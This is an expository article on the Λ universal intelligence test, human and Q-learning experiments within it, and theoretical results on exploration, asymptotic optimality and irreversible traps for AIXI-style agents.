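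A simpler environment in *Measuring universal intelligence* is balanced although its Good and Evil need not behave alike. They move on a grid of 9 by 9 cells whose opposite edges join, and each has its own path. In one case Good always goes left and Evil always goes right. The reward depends on the learner's distance from each of them:

$$r = \frac{1}{d(\pi,\text{Good})+1} - \frac{1}{d(\pi,\text{Evil})+1}$$

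A learner in Good's cell with Evil four cells away receives $1 - 1/5 = 0.8$. On this grid, a random agent visits all cells equally often in the long run, so its average reward is zero even if Good and Evil take different paths. On an irregular graph, it visits some cells far more often than others. If Good's program kept it in the frequently visited cells and Evil's kept it in the rarely visited ones, a random agent would have a positive average reward. Giving Good and Evil the same program and random starting cells prevents this.

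The grid also differs from Λ in that movement can reveal which agent is Good. If Good always goes left and Evil always goes right, direction identifies them as reliably as a symbol would. In Λ, the shared program has no information about which of the two it is controlling, so the learner can't tell them apart by their movements and has to use the rewards.

Balance is a property of the environments, and it leaves open whether a learner's prior should treat reward and punishment symmetrically too.

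### Changing places during a session

Random starting cells balance the environment on average, but a single session can still be unbalanced. In one of Insa Cabrera's examples, Good and Evil move around a ring of cells. Both step right if the learner shares a cell with either of them, and left otherwise. From one starting position, the learner can meet Evil but never Good.

Hernández-Orallo's solution was to make Good and Evil swap positions at random intervals, so that the swaps won't coincide with a regular cycle in the objects' behaviour. The environment draws a random number between 1 and $n_c^{\,n_a}$, where $n_c$ is the number of cells and $n_a$ the number of actions. It waits that many steps, swaps the two objects, and draws again. Insa Cabrera concludes that Λ is "strongly balanced", meaning that a random agent's expected reward is 0 from any point in the session onwards. This can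 hold only for the long-run average, because the steps before the next swap may still favour one side.

### Removing the symbols

These exchanges matter a great deal if the learner can't see the symbols. Suppose it sees $\odot$ for both Good and Evil, as the other objects do. It might still work out from a reward which one is Good, and then follow that one by its position, as with the trackable visitors. But when the two exchange positions, what it sees doesn't change, so it loses track of which is which, as it would after the visitors' unseen swap at night. A learner that sees the symbols can watch $\oplus$ and $\ominus$ change places, so it keeps what it has learned about them.

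In the two-cell world, with Good and Evil moving at every step, the symbols don't help at the start because the learner doesn't yet know what they mean. With or without them, it can move once and see whether it receives 0.5 or −0.5. If the reward is negative, it stays put for one step, and after that it moves every time.

Suppose Good and Evil exchange positions just before a step. A learner that sees the symbols and has learned what they mean can detect that it is now beside Good. It stays put once, receives 0 instead of 0.5, and then carries on. A learner without symbols moves as usual and receives −0.5. It detects the exchange only after receiving that reward, and it still has to stay put for a step. The exchange reduces the first learner's total reward by 0.5 and the second's by 1.5.

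How often this happens depends on the size of the world. With two cells and two actions, the interval is at most 4 steps and averages 2.5, so anything the learner finds out is soon out of date. With nine cells and three actions, the interval can be as long as 729 steps and averages 365. A learner without symbols could then use what it learned from a few rewards for hundreds of steps, provided it keeps both agents in view. It may not be able to, because descriptions of Λ differ on how much of the graph the learner sees. In the summary by Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, it sees only the adjacent cells, so it may be unable to identify an unmarked agent that leaves those cells and comes back.

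If Good and Evil swapped positions with probability 1/2 before every step, and the learner couldn't see the swaps, it would face even odds before every step, as in the reshuffled house.

### Programs in the original, repeated sequences in the prototype

In the full version of Λ, the generator writes the shared program at random in a Turing-complete language, which can express any possible computation. Programs in this language are Markov algorithms, which are lists of rules for replacing one piece of text with another. An object's observation is the input, and the rules rewrite it until they produce an action. Two special symbols store and retrieve text, which gives the object a memory. For example, Good and Evil could stay close to another object for a while and then run away from it for the same length of time. The language is flexible enough that Hernández-Orallo wrote noughts and crosses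 as an environment in Λ.

The random program generator favours short programs, and Insa-Cabrera and colleagues report that the resulting agents were very unsophisticated and that it was hard to find any social behaviour in them.

The prototype that researchers used is simpler still. In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Good and Evil repeat a random sequence of actions such as 201210200, where each digit is an action and 0 means staying put. If an action isn't available in a cell, the agent stays there. The two follow the sequence in step but from different cells, so the same digit can take them in different directions. They ignore the learner. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues later restored a little responsiveness by making Good and Evil avoid cells that contain other agents.

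The prototype called Λone also changes how rewards work. Good, Evil and the learner move at the same time, then Good and Evil leave their rewards in the cells they have just entered. The environment deletes all older rewards, so there is no trail, and the learner collects whatever is in its own cell. In the full version, a learner can collect Good's reward by entering the cell Good has just left. In Λone it has to enter the cell Good is about to enter, which it can only do consistently by predicting Good's next move. Evil repeats the same sequence of moves, so the learner can study the pattern by watching either agent, but it needs the rewards to find out which one to join.

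## How have people and learning algorithms done in these tests?

In 2011, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues gave a prototype of the Λ test, later named Λone, to 20 people and to Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns by trial and error. On average, the people scored slightly lower than the algorithm.

### Twenty people and Q-learning

Q-learning keeps a table with one entry for every combination of a state and an action. The entry $Q(s,a)$ is an estimate of the discounted reward that follows if the learner takes action $a$ in state $s$. After each step the algorithm corrects the entry it has just used:

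$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big]$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $s'$ the new state. The learning rate $\alpha$ was 0.05, so each correction moved an entry 5% of the way towards the latest estimate. The discount factor $\gamma$ was 0.35, which means the algorithm effectively planned about a step and a half ahead. The researchers chose these values by trying 400 combinations in 1,000 sessions each, so Q-learning was well tuned for the test.

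The learning algorithm's states listed which agents were in each cell. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* gives the example 101|000|010, which describes three cells. Within each cell, the first digit stands for Good, the second for Evil and the third for the learner, so Good and the learner are in the first cell and Evil is in the third. This fixed order distinguishes Good from Evil in the algorithm's table, but every entry starts at the same value, so the algorithm has no initial preference for either.

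The people saw a row of coloured squares, with thick borders around those they could reach. The symbols for Good and Evil changed from one exercise to the next. After each move, an arrow pointed up for a positive reward or down for a negative one. The screen showed no running total, because the designers thought a bad total might discourage some people and spur others on. Participants knew which symbol was theirs and that they should collect as many positive rewards as possible. They had to discover that two of the other symbols controlled the rewards.

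The 20 participants were PhD students, researchers or teaching staff from a university department, aged 20 to 50. Each did seven exercises, with three cells in the first and nine in the last. The exercises grew from 20 moves to 80 and totalled 350 moves, or about 23 minutes at four seconds a move. They were long enough for a sequence of average length to repeat seven to nine times. Q-learning did the same exercises separately, with Good and Evil making the same moves.

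| | People | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.237 | 0.259 |
| Standard deviation | 0.150 | 0.122 |
| Correlation between complexity and reward | −0.257 | −0.444 |

The difference between the averages was not statistically significant ($P = 0.506$). If people and Q-learning were equally good at the test, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about half the time. But the sample of 20 people was small, and the reported test statistic implies that the true gap could plausibly be anything from about 0.05 in people's favour to 0.09 in the algorithm's.

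The number of cells made no significant difference to the scores, but the complexity of Good and Evil's sequence did. The researchers estimated complexity by measuring the sequence's size after compressing it with ordinary file-compression software. Complexity accounts for about 7% of the variation in people's scores and 20% in Q-learning's. The researchers suggest that complexity affected people less because they could carry experience from one exercise to the next, while Q-learning started afresh each time.

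In a questionnaire afterwards, most participants said they had not understood how the exercises worked until about halfway through the test, and had mostly moved at random before that. The great majority eventually noticed the two agents and realised that each followed a pattern, although they found the patterns hard to memorise. Nobody noticed that Good and Evil followed the same pattern. So people can learn which of two agents to join without realising that they behave alike.

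### How much of the score comes from telling Good from Evil?

An agent that ignores both the symbols and the rewards averages 0 in a balanced environment. An average of 0.24 over 140 exercises is far too high to be luck, so people must have used the rewards. But they could have done so without identifying Good. A player who ignores the symbols, stays put after a positive reward and moves away after a negative one would also average above 0, because Good and Evil sometimes stand still.

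Two artificial agents with inside knowledge give an idea of what identifying Good is worth. Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2011), in *Evaluating a reinforcement learning algorithm with a general intelligence test*, compared them with Q-learning and a random agent. The "trivial follower" knows from the start which symbol is Good. If it can reach Good's current cell, it goes there, and otherwise it moves at random while trying to avoid Evil. The "oracle" also knows which cell Good will enter next. In one environment with eight cells, the four agents had these average rewards after 10,000 steps:

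| Agent | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Random | 0 |
| Trivial follower | about 0.5 |
| Q-learning | about 0.625 |
| Oracle | about 0.83 |

The follower heads for the cell where Good is now, so it mainly catches up when Good stands still. In this environment, Good's sequence was 203210200, in which four of the nine steps are instructions to stand still. Knowing which agent is Good was therefore worth about 0.5, and knowing its next move was worth another 0.33. Q-learning started with neither piece of information but overtook the follower, so it must have learned something about Good's route as well.

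The researchers then generated 100 environments with three cells and 100 with nine. Q-learning overtook the follower in these too, but more slowly when there were more cells. More complex environments lowered Q-learning's score but hardly affected the other three agents' scores. One likely reason is that its table records where everyone is but not how far Good and Evil are in their sequence. The sequences in these experiments averaged about 100 moves, so the same arrangement of agents could come before several different moves. AIXI wouldn't have this difficulty, because it uses its whole history.

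A score in Λ depends on whether the learner realises that the symbols matter, works out which one is Good, reaches it through an unfamiliar graph and predicts where it will go. A learner that has identified Good but keeps arriving a step late may score no better than one that hasn't identified it. The studies report average rewards, but not how often a learner chose Good when it could have joined either agent, which would measure discrimination more directly. Another option would be to swap the two symbols halfway through a session and see whether the learner starts following Evil.

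### Crowded environments

Q-learning did much worse when other agents joined the environment. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* describes an early experiment in which Q-learning shared the same cells with the random agent, the follower and the oracle. The follower and the oracle did as well as before. If two agents entered a cell containing a reward of 0.5, each received the full 0.5, so competition for rewards can't have caused Q-learning's drop in score.

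In their 2012 study, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues added competition and two more learning algorithms, SARSA and QV-learning. Agents in the same cell now split its reward equally. SARSA is a variant of Q-learning that updates its table using the action it takes next rather than the best action available. QV-learning also keeps a separate estimate of how good each state is. All the environments had nine cells, and each result is an average over 100 environments.

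| Agents in the environment | Steps | Average reward of the three learning algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 10,000 | approaching the follower's, which was slightly above 0.5 |
| All six, competing | 10,000 | about the same as the random agent's |
| The three learners and the random agent | 10,000 | below 0.02 |
| The three learners only | 100,000 | near 0.2 for Q-learning and SARSA, around 0.1 for QV-learning |

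The researchers concluded that the learners did poorly because their tables had too many states, since every additional agent multiplies the arrangements that a learner has to treat separately. The oracle and the follower don't seem to have caused the problem by taking all the good rewards, because the follower did reasonably well alongside the oracle, and the learners still did poorly when both were removed.

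A rough count shows how large the effect is. In a world of nine cells, Good can be in any of nine and Evil in any of the other eight. Each further agent can be in any of the nine, so with $k$ further agents the number of arrangements is at most

$$9 \times 8 \times 9^{k}$$

For a learner on its own, this gives 648 arrangements. For three learners there are 52,488, for four agents 472,392, and for all six about 38 million. A learner can visit at most 10,000 arrangements in 10,000 steps. Even three learners with 100,000 steps would average fewer than two visits to each. Some arrangements never occur, because Good and Evil repeat a fixed sequence, but the table is still far too large to fill in.

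The entries are also independent of one another. If Q-learning finds that joining Good brings reward when a bystander is in cell 4, it learns nothing about what to do when the bystander is in cell 5. The table has no entry for the general fact that Good is the agent to join. A learner whose hypotheses are programs can represent this fact once, in a short program that gives the rewards for joining Good and Evil wherever the bystanders are. So the collapse in crowded environments reflects a weakness of table-based learning and is poor evidence about universal agents. The researchers suggested trying algorithms that build a model of the environment or generalise from one state to another.

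Their last comparison is less clear than the others because they removed the random agent and also allowed ten times as many steps. Either change could explain the improvement.

Crowding also unbalances the environment. The better agents take most of the positive rewards and leave the negative ones, so a random agent averages less than 0. We therefore no longer expect a player who can't tell Good from Evil to score 0.

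The researchers also tested cooperation, in which every agent received the group's average reward. In a group of four, a learner that joins Good receives only a quarter of the reward it earned, plus a quarter of what the other three earned, so its rewards are much weaker evidence about Good and Evil. The three learners and the random agent did worse in cooperation than in competition. Without the random agent, and with many more steps, the learners did slightly better in cooperation, and SARSA improved the most.

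Finally, a team of two Q-learning agents played against a team of two SARSA agents. The teams did not differ significantly, but one member of a team typically averaged around 0.13 and the other close to 0. The researchers took this gap as a sign that the two members had different roles. However, they always listed the better member of each pair first, which would produce some gap even between equally good players.

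### The search for a common scale

The researchers assumed that people are more intelligent than Q-learning, so they treated the nearly equal scores as a failure of the test. The test could rank reinforcement learning algorithms sensibly, but it couldn't place people and algorithms on the same scale. They noted a similar problem with IQ tests, on which a fairly simple program had done well in 2003. Another interpretation is that the test correctly measured a narrow skill that people happen not to be very good at, though a universal intelligence test is supposed to measure more than that.

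In their paper on Λone, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues list several features that may have helped the algorithm. The environments were simple enough for its table to handle. The exercises were independent, so people could make little use of what they had learned earlier. Good and Evil didn't react to anyone, and there was no noise. Harder exercises might not have favoured people, though, because participants already found some of the more complex patterns very difficult.

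In *Turing Tests with Turing Machines*, Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues suggest a more basic explanation. Human intelligence developed among other agents of similar intelligence, but a randomly generated environment is very unlikely to contain an agent with even a little intelligence. They also note that in the Legg-Hutter measure, environments shorter than 8 bits can receive more than 99% of the weight.

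Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence*, had already proposed a remedy, the Darwin-Wallace distribution, named after Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace. It fills the test environments with opponents that have survived a selection process. The process starts with an environment $\mu$ and $m$ agents $\pi_1,\ldots,\pi_m$, all drawn independently with a preference for short programs:

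$$p_0(\mu,\pi_1,\ldots,\pi_m) = 2^{-K(\mu)}\prod_{j=1}^{m}2^{-K(\pi_j)}$$

The agents then interact. After each step, an agent whose average reward so far is $R_j$ dies with probability

$$d(R_j) = \delta\,\frac{1-R_j}{2}+\varepsilon$$

and a new one takes its place. The numbers $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ are small constants. With $\delta = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, an agent that always receives the highest reward has a 1% chance of dying at each step. The chance is 6% for an agent that averages 0 and 11% for one that always receives the lowest reward. There is also a small fixed chance at each step that a new environment replaces the old one while the agents remain. This favours agents that can adapt over agents that suit one particular environment.

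After $i$ steps, each agent has some probability $q_i(\pi)$ of being in the population, and the Darwin-Wallace distribution of degree $i$ is

$$p_i(\mu,\pi_1,\ldots,\pi_m) = 2^{-K(\mu)}\prod_{j=1}^{m}q_i(\pi_j)$$

The larger $i$ is, the more likely a test is to include opponents that can do well among other capable agents. The process involves no reproduction, inheritance or mutation, and all agents have the same "body", meaning the same possible actions and observations.

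Nobody can compute this distribution exactly, since it depends on Kolmogorov complexity. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues propose approximating it with a series of tests. Researchers would put existing algorithms into shared environments, keep those that score well, and use them as opponents in the next test. They might drop a very capable agent because it did badly in an early test, but they could bring it back later.

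The 2012 results complicate this plan because a single random agent may already greatly lower the scores of table-based learners, so a low score among other agents doesn't show that those agents were intelligent. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues guessed that people would cope with a crowd that defeats these algorithms, which would finally separate the two groups. They suggested repeating the human experiment in a crowded environment, but no such experiment appears in the list of papers on the anYnt project's *Anytime Universal Intelligence* page, which covers the group's work on these tests up to about 2013. They also suggested removing Good and Evil and letting every agent leave rewards for the others. A learner would then have to find out whether each agent it met was helpful or harmful.

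Later work focused more on groups of agents. Chmait's thesis on collective intelligence used a related environment called Λ* (lambda star). In *Factors of Collective Intelligence*, Chmait, Dowe and colleagues (2016) examined when a group does better than its members would alone. This is a different question from whether one learner can tell a helpful agent from a harmful one.

### Has anyone tested AIXI in Λ?

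Apparently no one has published a test of any approximation of AIXI in Λ. The obvious candidate is MC-AIXI, a program that replaces AIXI's search through all possible programs with a mixture of simpler predictive models, and plans by sampling possible futures. In their 2011 study of Q-learning, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues wrote that they wanted to test MC-AIXI "soon". The project ended in December 2011, and its page mentions MC-AIXI only as related work.

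*Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) tested MC-AIXI on a similar problem, a version of the standard problem Tiger. The agent must choose between two doors that look the same, one hiding a tiger and the other a treasure. It can listen for the tiger first, but what it hears is sometimes misleading. MC-AIXI learned to play about as well as possible. It also did well in small mazes, noughts and crosses, and a simple form of poker.

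*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes a different universal test, whose environments are randomly generated programs in a very small programming language. With 100,000 steps per environment, MC-AIXI scored higher than several versions of Q-learning. But it learned slowly, and the researchers' first attempts to make it score as well in shorter runs failed. It would probably need far more than the 20 to 80 moves that people had in each Λone exercise.

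## When will a universal agent learn which agent is which?

Nobody has tested AIXI in Λ, but part of its behaviour there follows from theory. Every environment in Λ is computable, so AIXI's prior gives each one a positive weight. AIXI will therefore come to predict the rewards at the meetings it has, but this doesn't guarantee that it will have enough meetings to find out which agent is which.

### What the learner comes to predict

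The mixture $\xi$ is a weighted sum that includes the true environment $\mu$, so it can never fall below $\mu$'s own share of the sum:

$$\xi(e_{1:t} \mid a_{1:t}) \;\geq\; 2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(e_{1:t} \mid a_{1:t})$$

Both sides of the inequality are probabilities of the whole sequence of percepts, given the actions. If $\mu$ is deterministic, it gives the percepts that actually arrive a probability of 1, so the product of the learner's predictions for them never falls below $2^{-K(\mu)}$. This product at least halves each time the learner gives the next percept a probability of 1/2 or less, so that can happen at most $K(\mu)$ times. If the shortest program for the house is 200 bits long, the learner will be this surprised at most 200 times, whatever it does. This limit also covers surprising rewards, because rewards are part of the percepts.

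With noise, even someone who knows the true rule makes errors, so the useful quantity is how many more the learner makes. Leike gives a bound for predicting a random sequence from a computable source. If a forecaster who knows the rule makes $D$ errors on average, the learner's expected number of extra errors is at most

$$K \ln 4 + \sqrt{2\,D\,K \ln 16}$$

where $K$ is the complexity of the rule. Take a learner that always follows the red hat, a true sign that shows 80% of the time, and a rule of 100 bits. Over a million meetings, the informed forecaster is wrong about 200,000 times, and the learner at most about 10,700 times more, or 1% of the meetings. Over the first thousand meetings, the bound allows 470 extra errors, which is hardly a guarantee at all.

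The bounds limit how many errors the learner makes but not when it makes them. Leike notes that the learner's confidence in a correct prediction can approach certainty more slowly than any computable function. For example, a house in which the visitors swap characters at step $10^{100}$ has a program only slightly longer than that of the ordinary house, and nothing the learner observes before that step is evidence against it.

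Correct predictions lead to correct values. Leike proves that for any policy $\pi$ and any environment $\mu$ with positive prior weight,

$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) \to 0$$

with probability 1, on the histories that $\pi$ and $\mu$ produce together. This is called on-policy value convergence. A learner that keeps following a policy eventually knows how much reward that policy will bring.

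### Visitors that the learner keeps meeting

We can apply the theorem to the visitors, although it doesn't mention other agents. Suppose they wear their hats and the learner follows each of them infinitely often, for example on alternate days. Its predictions at these meetings must approach the true probabilities. It therefore comes to expect mostly good things from following one hat and mostly bad things from following the other, and in this sense it has learned which is which. The same holds for visitors without hats if the learner can still track them, because its predictions depend on its whole history.

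When the visitors swap places unseen, the learner also learns how often they swap. It then assigns the correct probability to each visitor being in front of it, but in the reshuffled house that probability is still 50%.

The learner has to keep meeting both visitors, because what it learns about the one in the red hat may not be enough to identify the one in the blue hat.

### Is it worth following a stranger?

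The convergence theorem also holds for a learner that never leaves the hallway, but it guarantees only that such a learner correctly assigns a value of 0 to staying there.

AIXI leaves the hallway only if it expects to gain by it. Consider a single visitor whose character is unknown. With probability $p$ the visitor is good and every meeting brings +1. Otherwise a meeting costs 1. There is no noise, so one meeting settles the matter, and the learner can avoid a bad visitor from then on. Staying alone brings 0. A reward of 1 at every step has a discounted total of $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the expected gain from a trial is

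$$\frac{p}{1-\gamma} - (1-p)$$

This is positive when

$$p > \frac{1-\gamma}{2-\gamma}$$

Now suppose that a bad first meeting can't be undone and lowers reward by 1 at every later step as well. The loss is then multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma)$ too, so the discount factor cancels and the trial is worthwhile only if $p > 1/2$.

| Discount factor $\gamma$ | Threshold if a bad meeting costs 1 once | Threshold if it costs 1 at every step |
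|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0.9 | 1/11 | 1/2 |
| 0.99 | 1/101 | 1/2 |

A patient learner will try out very doubtful strangers if it can walk away afterwards. If it can't, patience makes no difference.

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $p = 1/20$, the learner stays in the hallway forever. If the visitor was good, the learner misses a reward of 1 at every step, and none of its predictions ever fails. This happens with only two candidate environments, both deterministic and both with positive weight. Sunehag and Hutter (2012) make the same point in general in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, that a Bayesian learner can fall short even with finitely many deterministic environments.

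Noise creates another way to miss a good visitor. Let the true sign show 80% of the time again, and let the learner start with even odds on a single visitor. At $\gamma = 0.9$, its best plan turns out to be to keep following until bad rewards outnumber good ones by two, and then to give up. At that point its odds on the visitor are 1 to 16, and in the hallway they stay there. A good visitor has an unlucky run of this kind with probability

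$$\left(\frac{0.2}{0.8}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{16}$$

so a learner that makes no mistake in its reasoning still abandons one good visitor in sixteen. At $\gamma = 0.99$ it waits for a deficit of three, and the share falls to one in 64.

The learner does better if it starts out certain that exactly one of two marked visitors is good, though AIXI doesn't start with this certainty. With it, bad experiences with the visitor in the red hat make the visitor in the blue hat more attractive. Following whichever visitor is more likely to be good never has an expected reward below 0, so the learner has no reason to stop. Each meeting gives it evidence about both visitors, and its odds on the truth grow without limit.

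### Why AIXI may stop exploring

Researchers hoped for a stronger guarantee, that AIXI would eventually act as well as if it had known its environment all along. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, distinguish two versions. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of a given class, the gap between the best possible value and its own value shrinks to zero:

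$$V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) \to 0$$

Here $V^*_\mu$ is the value of the best policy from the current history onwards. A policy is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over time shrinks to zero, so it can keep making mistakes forever as long as they become rare. In 2010 the computer scientist Laurent Orseau disproved Hutter's conjecture that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments.

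Leike's version of the proof is easy to adapt to the house example. Rewards range from 0 to 1, and the hallway gives 1/2 per step. If the learner follows the visitor, it goes on a tour that gives no reward. Tours that begin later last longer, so the learner's true value at the start of a late tour is close to 0.

Suppose AIXI went on such tours infinitely often. By value convergence, its own estimate of its prospects at the start of a late tour would also have to be close to 0. But AIXI's model of this house has predicted every percept correctly, so the model's weight is still at least its initial value, $w(\mu)$. In this house AIXI could get 1/2 per step by staying in the hallway, so its estimate of the best it can do is at least $w(\mu)/2$. This is a fixed positive number, which contradicts the estimate being close to 0, so AIXI goes on only finitely many tours.

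Suppose a second house is identical up to then, but following the visitor afterwards leads to a reward of 1 at every step. AIXI has the same history in both houses, so it makes the same choices. It stays in the hallway for a reward of 1/2 when it could get 1, and it never finds out. Orseau called this the "good enough effect".

Lattimore and Hutter extended the result from Bayesian learners to every deterministic policy, though only for strong optimality. In their first environment, the learner has two actions, "up", which gives a reward of 1/2, and "down", which gives 0. A strongly optimal policy must eventually stop choosing "down" for long stretches, which means three steps in a row when $\gamma = 0.9$. Let $T$ be a time after which the policy never does this again. In a second environment, three consecutive "downs" after time $T$ unlock a reward of 1, which continues for as long as the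 learner keeps choosing "down". A learner that did this would get 0 for two steps and 1 from the third step on, for a value of $0.9^2 = 0.81$. The policy never tries it and gets at most 0.5. For any discount factor, the same construction gives a permanent gap of at least 1/4. AIXI is deterministic, so *A Model-Free Universal AI* restates the result as a limit on AIXI, which can't be guaranteed to come within any margin smaller than 1/4 of the best value.

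In both proofs, the environment changes just after the learner has stopped exploring, which a visitor with a fixed character would not do. For ordinary visitors, the more relevant dangers are a low starting probability and an early run of bad luck. A suitably chosen prior can make the starting probability arbitrarily low.

### Agents that explore more

Several variants of AIXI keep exploring. In the earlier example, the noiseless visitor is good with probability 1/20, $\gamma = 0.9$, and a bad meeting causes a one-time loss of 1. AIXI never follows this visitor.

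A knowledge-seeking agent ignores reward and tries to learn as much as it can. In the version that Aslanides and colleagues call KL-KSA, the agent's utility is its information gain, the drop in the entropy of its weights. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, and for two hypotheses with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$ it is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

For $p = 1/20$, the uncertainty is 0.29 bits. A meeting removes all of it and the hallway removes none, so the agent follows the visitor immediately. Leike notes that such agents also learn the value of actions they don't take. But once the agent knows which visitor is good, it has no reason to prefer that one. It would follow a bad visitor just as readily if there were still something to learn.

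An older version seeks percepts that it considers improbable. It behaves like the newer one in a deterministic environment, but noise distracts it. In the reshuffled house, each reward is as unpredictable as a coin toss, so this agent would follow the visitors forever and learn nothing. An information-seeking agent that knew the rule of the house would have no reason to follow anyone, because it would expect to gain 0 bits.

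An agent can meet both aims by exploring in bursts. Lattimore and Hutter's agent normally acts as if it were in the first environment on a fixed list that fits its history. At step $k$ it starts a burst with probability $1/k$, and for about $\log k$ steps it chooses its actions at random. In its first million steps, it would start about 14 bursts and spend roughly 100 steps exploring. The bursts must grow because in some environments the agent finds a reward only after a long series of correct actions. Lattimore and Hutter prove that this agent is weakly optimal in all deterministic computable environments if it discounts rewards geometrically, as in this example.

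BayesExp, which Lattimore introduced in 2013, explores more purposefully. It repeats the following steps:

1. Calculate how much information the best exploratory policy would be expected to gain.
2. If this exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon_t$, follow that policy for one effective horizon, the period that contains all but a small fraction of the discounted future.
3. Otherwise, act as AIXI would for one step.

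The threshold $\varepsilon_t$ falls towards zero over time, so BayesExp follows the doubtful visitor as soon as $\varepsilon_t$ drops below 0.29 bits. If the visitor is good, the AIXI part of the agent takes advantage of this from then on. If not, it goes back to the hallway.

Thompson sampling relies on chance instead of a threshold. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current weights, acts as if that environment were the true one for an effective horizon, and then draws again. While the agent stays in the hallway, its weights don't change, so each draw has a 1 in 20 chance of sending it after the visitor. This takes 20 draws on average, and the chance that it hasn't happened after 100 is about 0.6%. If rewards are noiseless, one meeting is then enough to tell which agent is which.

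When rewards are noisy, a Thompson sampling agent keeps to its plan for a whole effective horizon, even if the rewards are bad. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a horizon that covers 95% of the future is 29 steps, and the agent would lose about 17 points by following a bad visitor for that long. Leike gives another example in which Thompson sampling is wasteful. One action gives a reward of slightly less than 1, exactly one of $n$ others gives 1, and the rest give 0. A sufficiently impatient Bayesian learner takes the first action, while Thompson sampling tries about $n/2$ of the others before it finds the best one.

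BayesExp is weakly optimal if its effective horizon grows more slowly than time. Thompson sampling is optimal "in mean", meaning its expected gap shrinks to zero. Strong optimality is also possible. Lattimore and Hutter's impossibility proof applies only to deterministic policies, and a policy that explores at random may have no time $T$ after which it is certain not to explore. The agent Inq, from *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), explores with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn, and is strongly optimal under geometric discounting.

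AIQI, the agent in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, instead explores at a constant rate. It predicts the total reward that will follow each action, without modelling the environment. If it picks a random action on 2% of steps and can only follow or stay, it will follow even a known bad visitor on 1% of steps forever. It is therefore only guaranteed to come within a chosen margin of the best value. The guarantee also requires the correct predictor, which depends on AIQI's own behaviour, to be among its candidates.

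Sunehag and Hutter's remedy is an optimistic agent, which acts as if it is in the most favourable environment consistent with the evidence. It treats every stranger as good until a meeting proves otherwise. Sunehag and Hutter prove that optimism leads to optimal behaviour when the class of environments is finite or compact, but the class of all computable environments is neither.

### When the first mistake is final

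In all these remedies, the learner accepts a bad meeting in order to gain information. Suppose instead that it can follow only one of two visitors, one in a red hat and one in a blue hat, and only once. The good visitor leads it to a room with a reward of 1 at every step, the bad one to a room with a reward of 0 at every step, and the door locks behind it. The first reward reveals which visitor was which, but by then the learner can't use the information.

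Leike describes the same situation with two actions, one leading to "heaven" and the other to "hell", and a second environment where the actions are swapped. Whichever action the learner chooses, in one of the two environments it will have lost $m$ points after $m$ steps compared with the best policy. Tossing a coin only changes this to an expected loss of $m/2$ in both. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) explains that no general guarantee is possible here because the learner can't ignore an untried action that might lead to paradise, but the same action might lead to disaster.

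Asymptotic optimality hides this problem because it compares the learner with the best policy *from its current position*. In the locked room with a reward of 0, every policy does equally badly, so the learner counts as optimal. Aslanides therefore recommends treating this standard with some skepticism. An optimal learner also has to investigate possible traps, in case one contains something valuable. Leike, crediting the philosopher Toby Ord, writes that a learner either gets caught in a trap or is not asymptotically optimal.

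AIXI's reluctance to explore can be an advantage here. Suppose the learner can also stay in the hallway, and the visitor is good with probability 1/1000. Following a good visitor gives a reward of 1 at every step, following a bad one gives −1, and the choice is irreversible. AIXI's threshold for following is 1/2, so it stays. The remaining uncertainty is 0.011 bits, and once BayesExp's exploration threshold falls below this, it follows the visitor despite a 99.9% chance of permanent loss. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) acknowledges that BayesExp has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Thompson sampling will also follow the visitor sooner or later, since each draw has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making it do so. But AIXI isn't especially careful either, since it would accept a 49% chance of permanent loss if the visitor were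 good with probability 51%.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove a general result of this kind in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. If the true environment offers no way to get close to the maximum reward for ever, then for a strongly optimal agent, every conceivable event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. The agent's own destruction is one such event, so if a visitor who can destroy the agent keeps coming back, the agent will eventually either be destroyed or lose the ability to follow that visitor. Much of reinforcement learning avoids the issue by assuming that an agent can always get from any situation to any other. Leike uses a related assumption, that the harm from past mistakes fades over time. Under this assumption and some conditions on the discounting, an agent that is optimal in mean has an average loss per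 step, compared with the best policy, that shrinks to zero.

Without such an assumption, the learner needs outside help or more modest aims. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies learning when harm can be irreparable and no mentor is available. It proves two impossibility results, then presents a cautious algorithm that may abstain from acting, which in the house example would mean staying in the hallway. The algorithm's average loss shrinks to zero if its inputs come from a fixed distribution.

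Cohen and colleagues' agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose its actions. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers falls to zero. A mentor who recognises the visitors could show Mentee which one to follow without exposing it to the other. However, if the mentor can't tell them apart and avoids both, Mentee can do as well as the mentor by avoiding both too.

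## How much does the prior decide?

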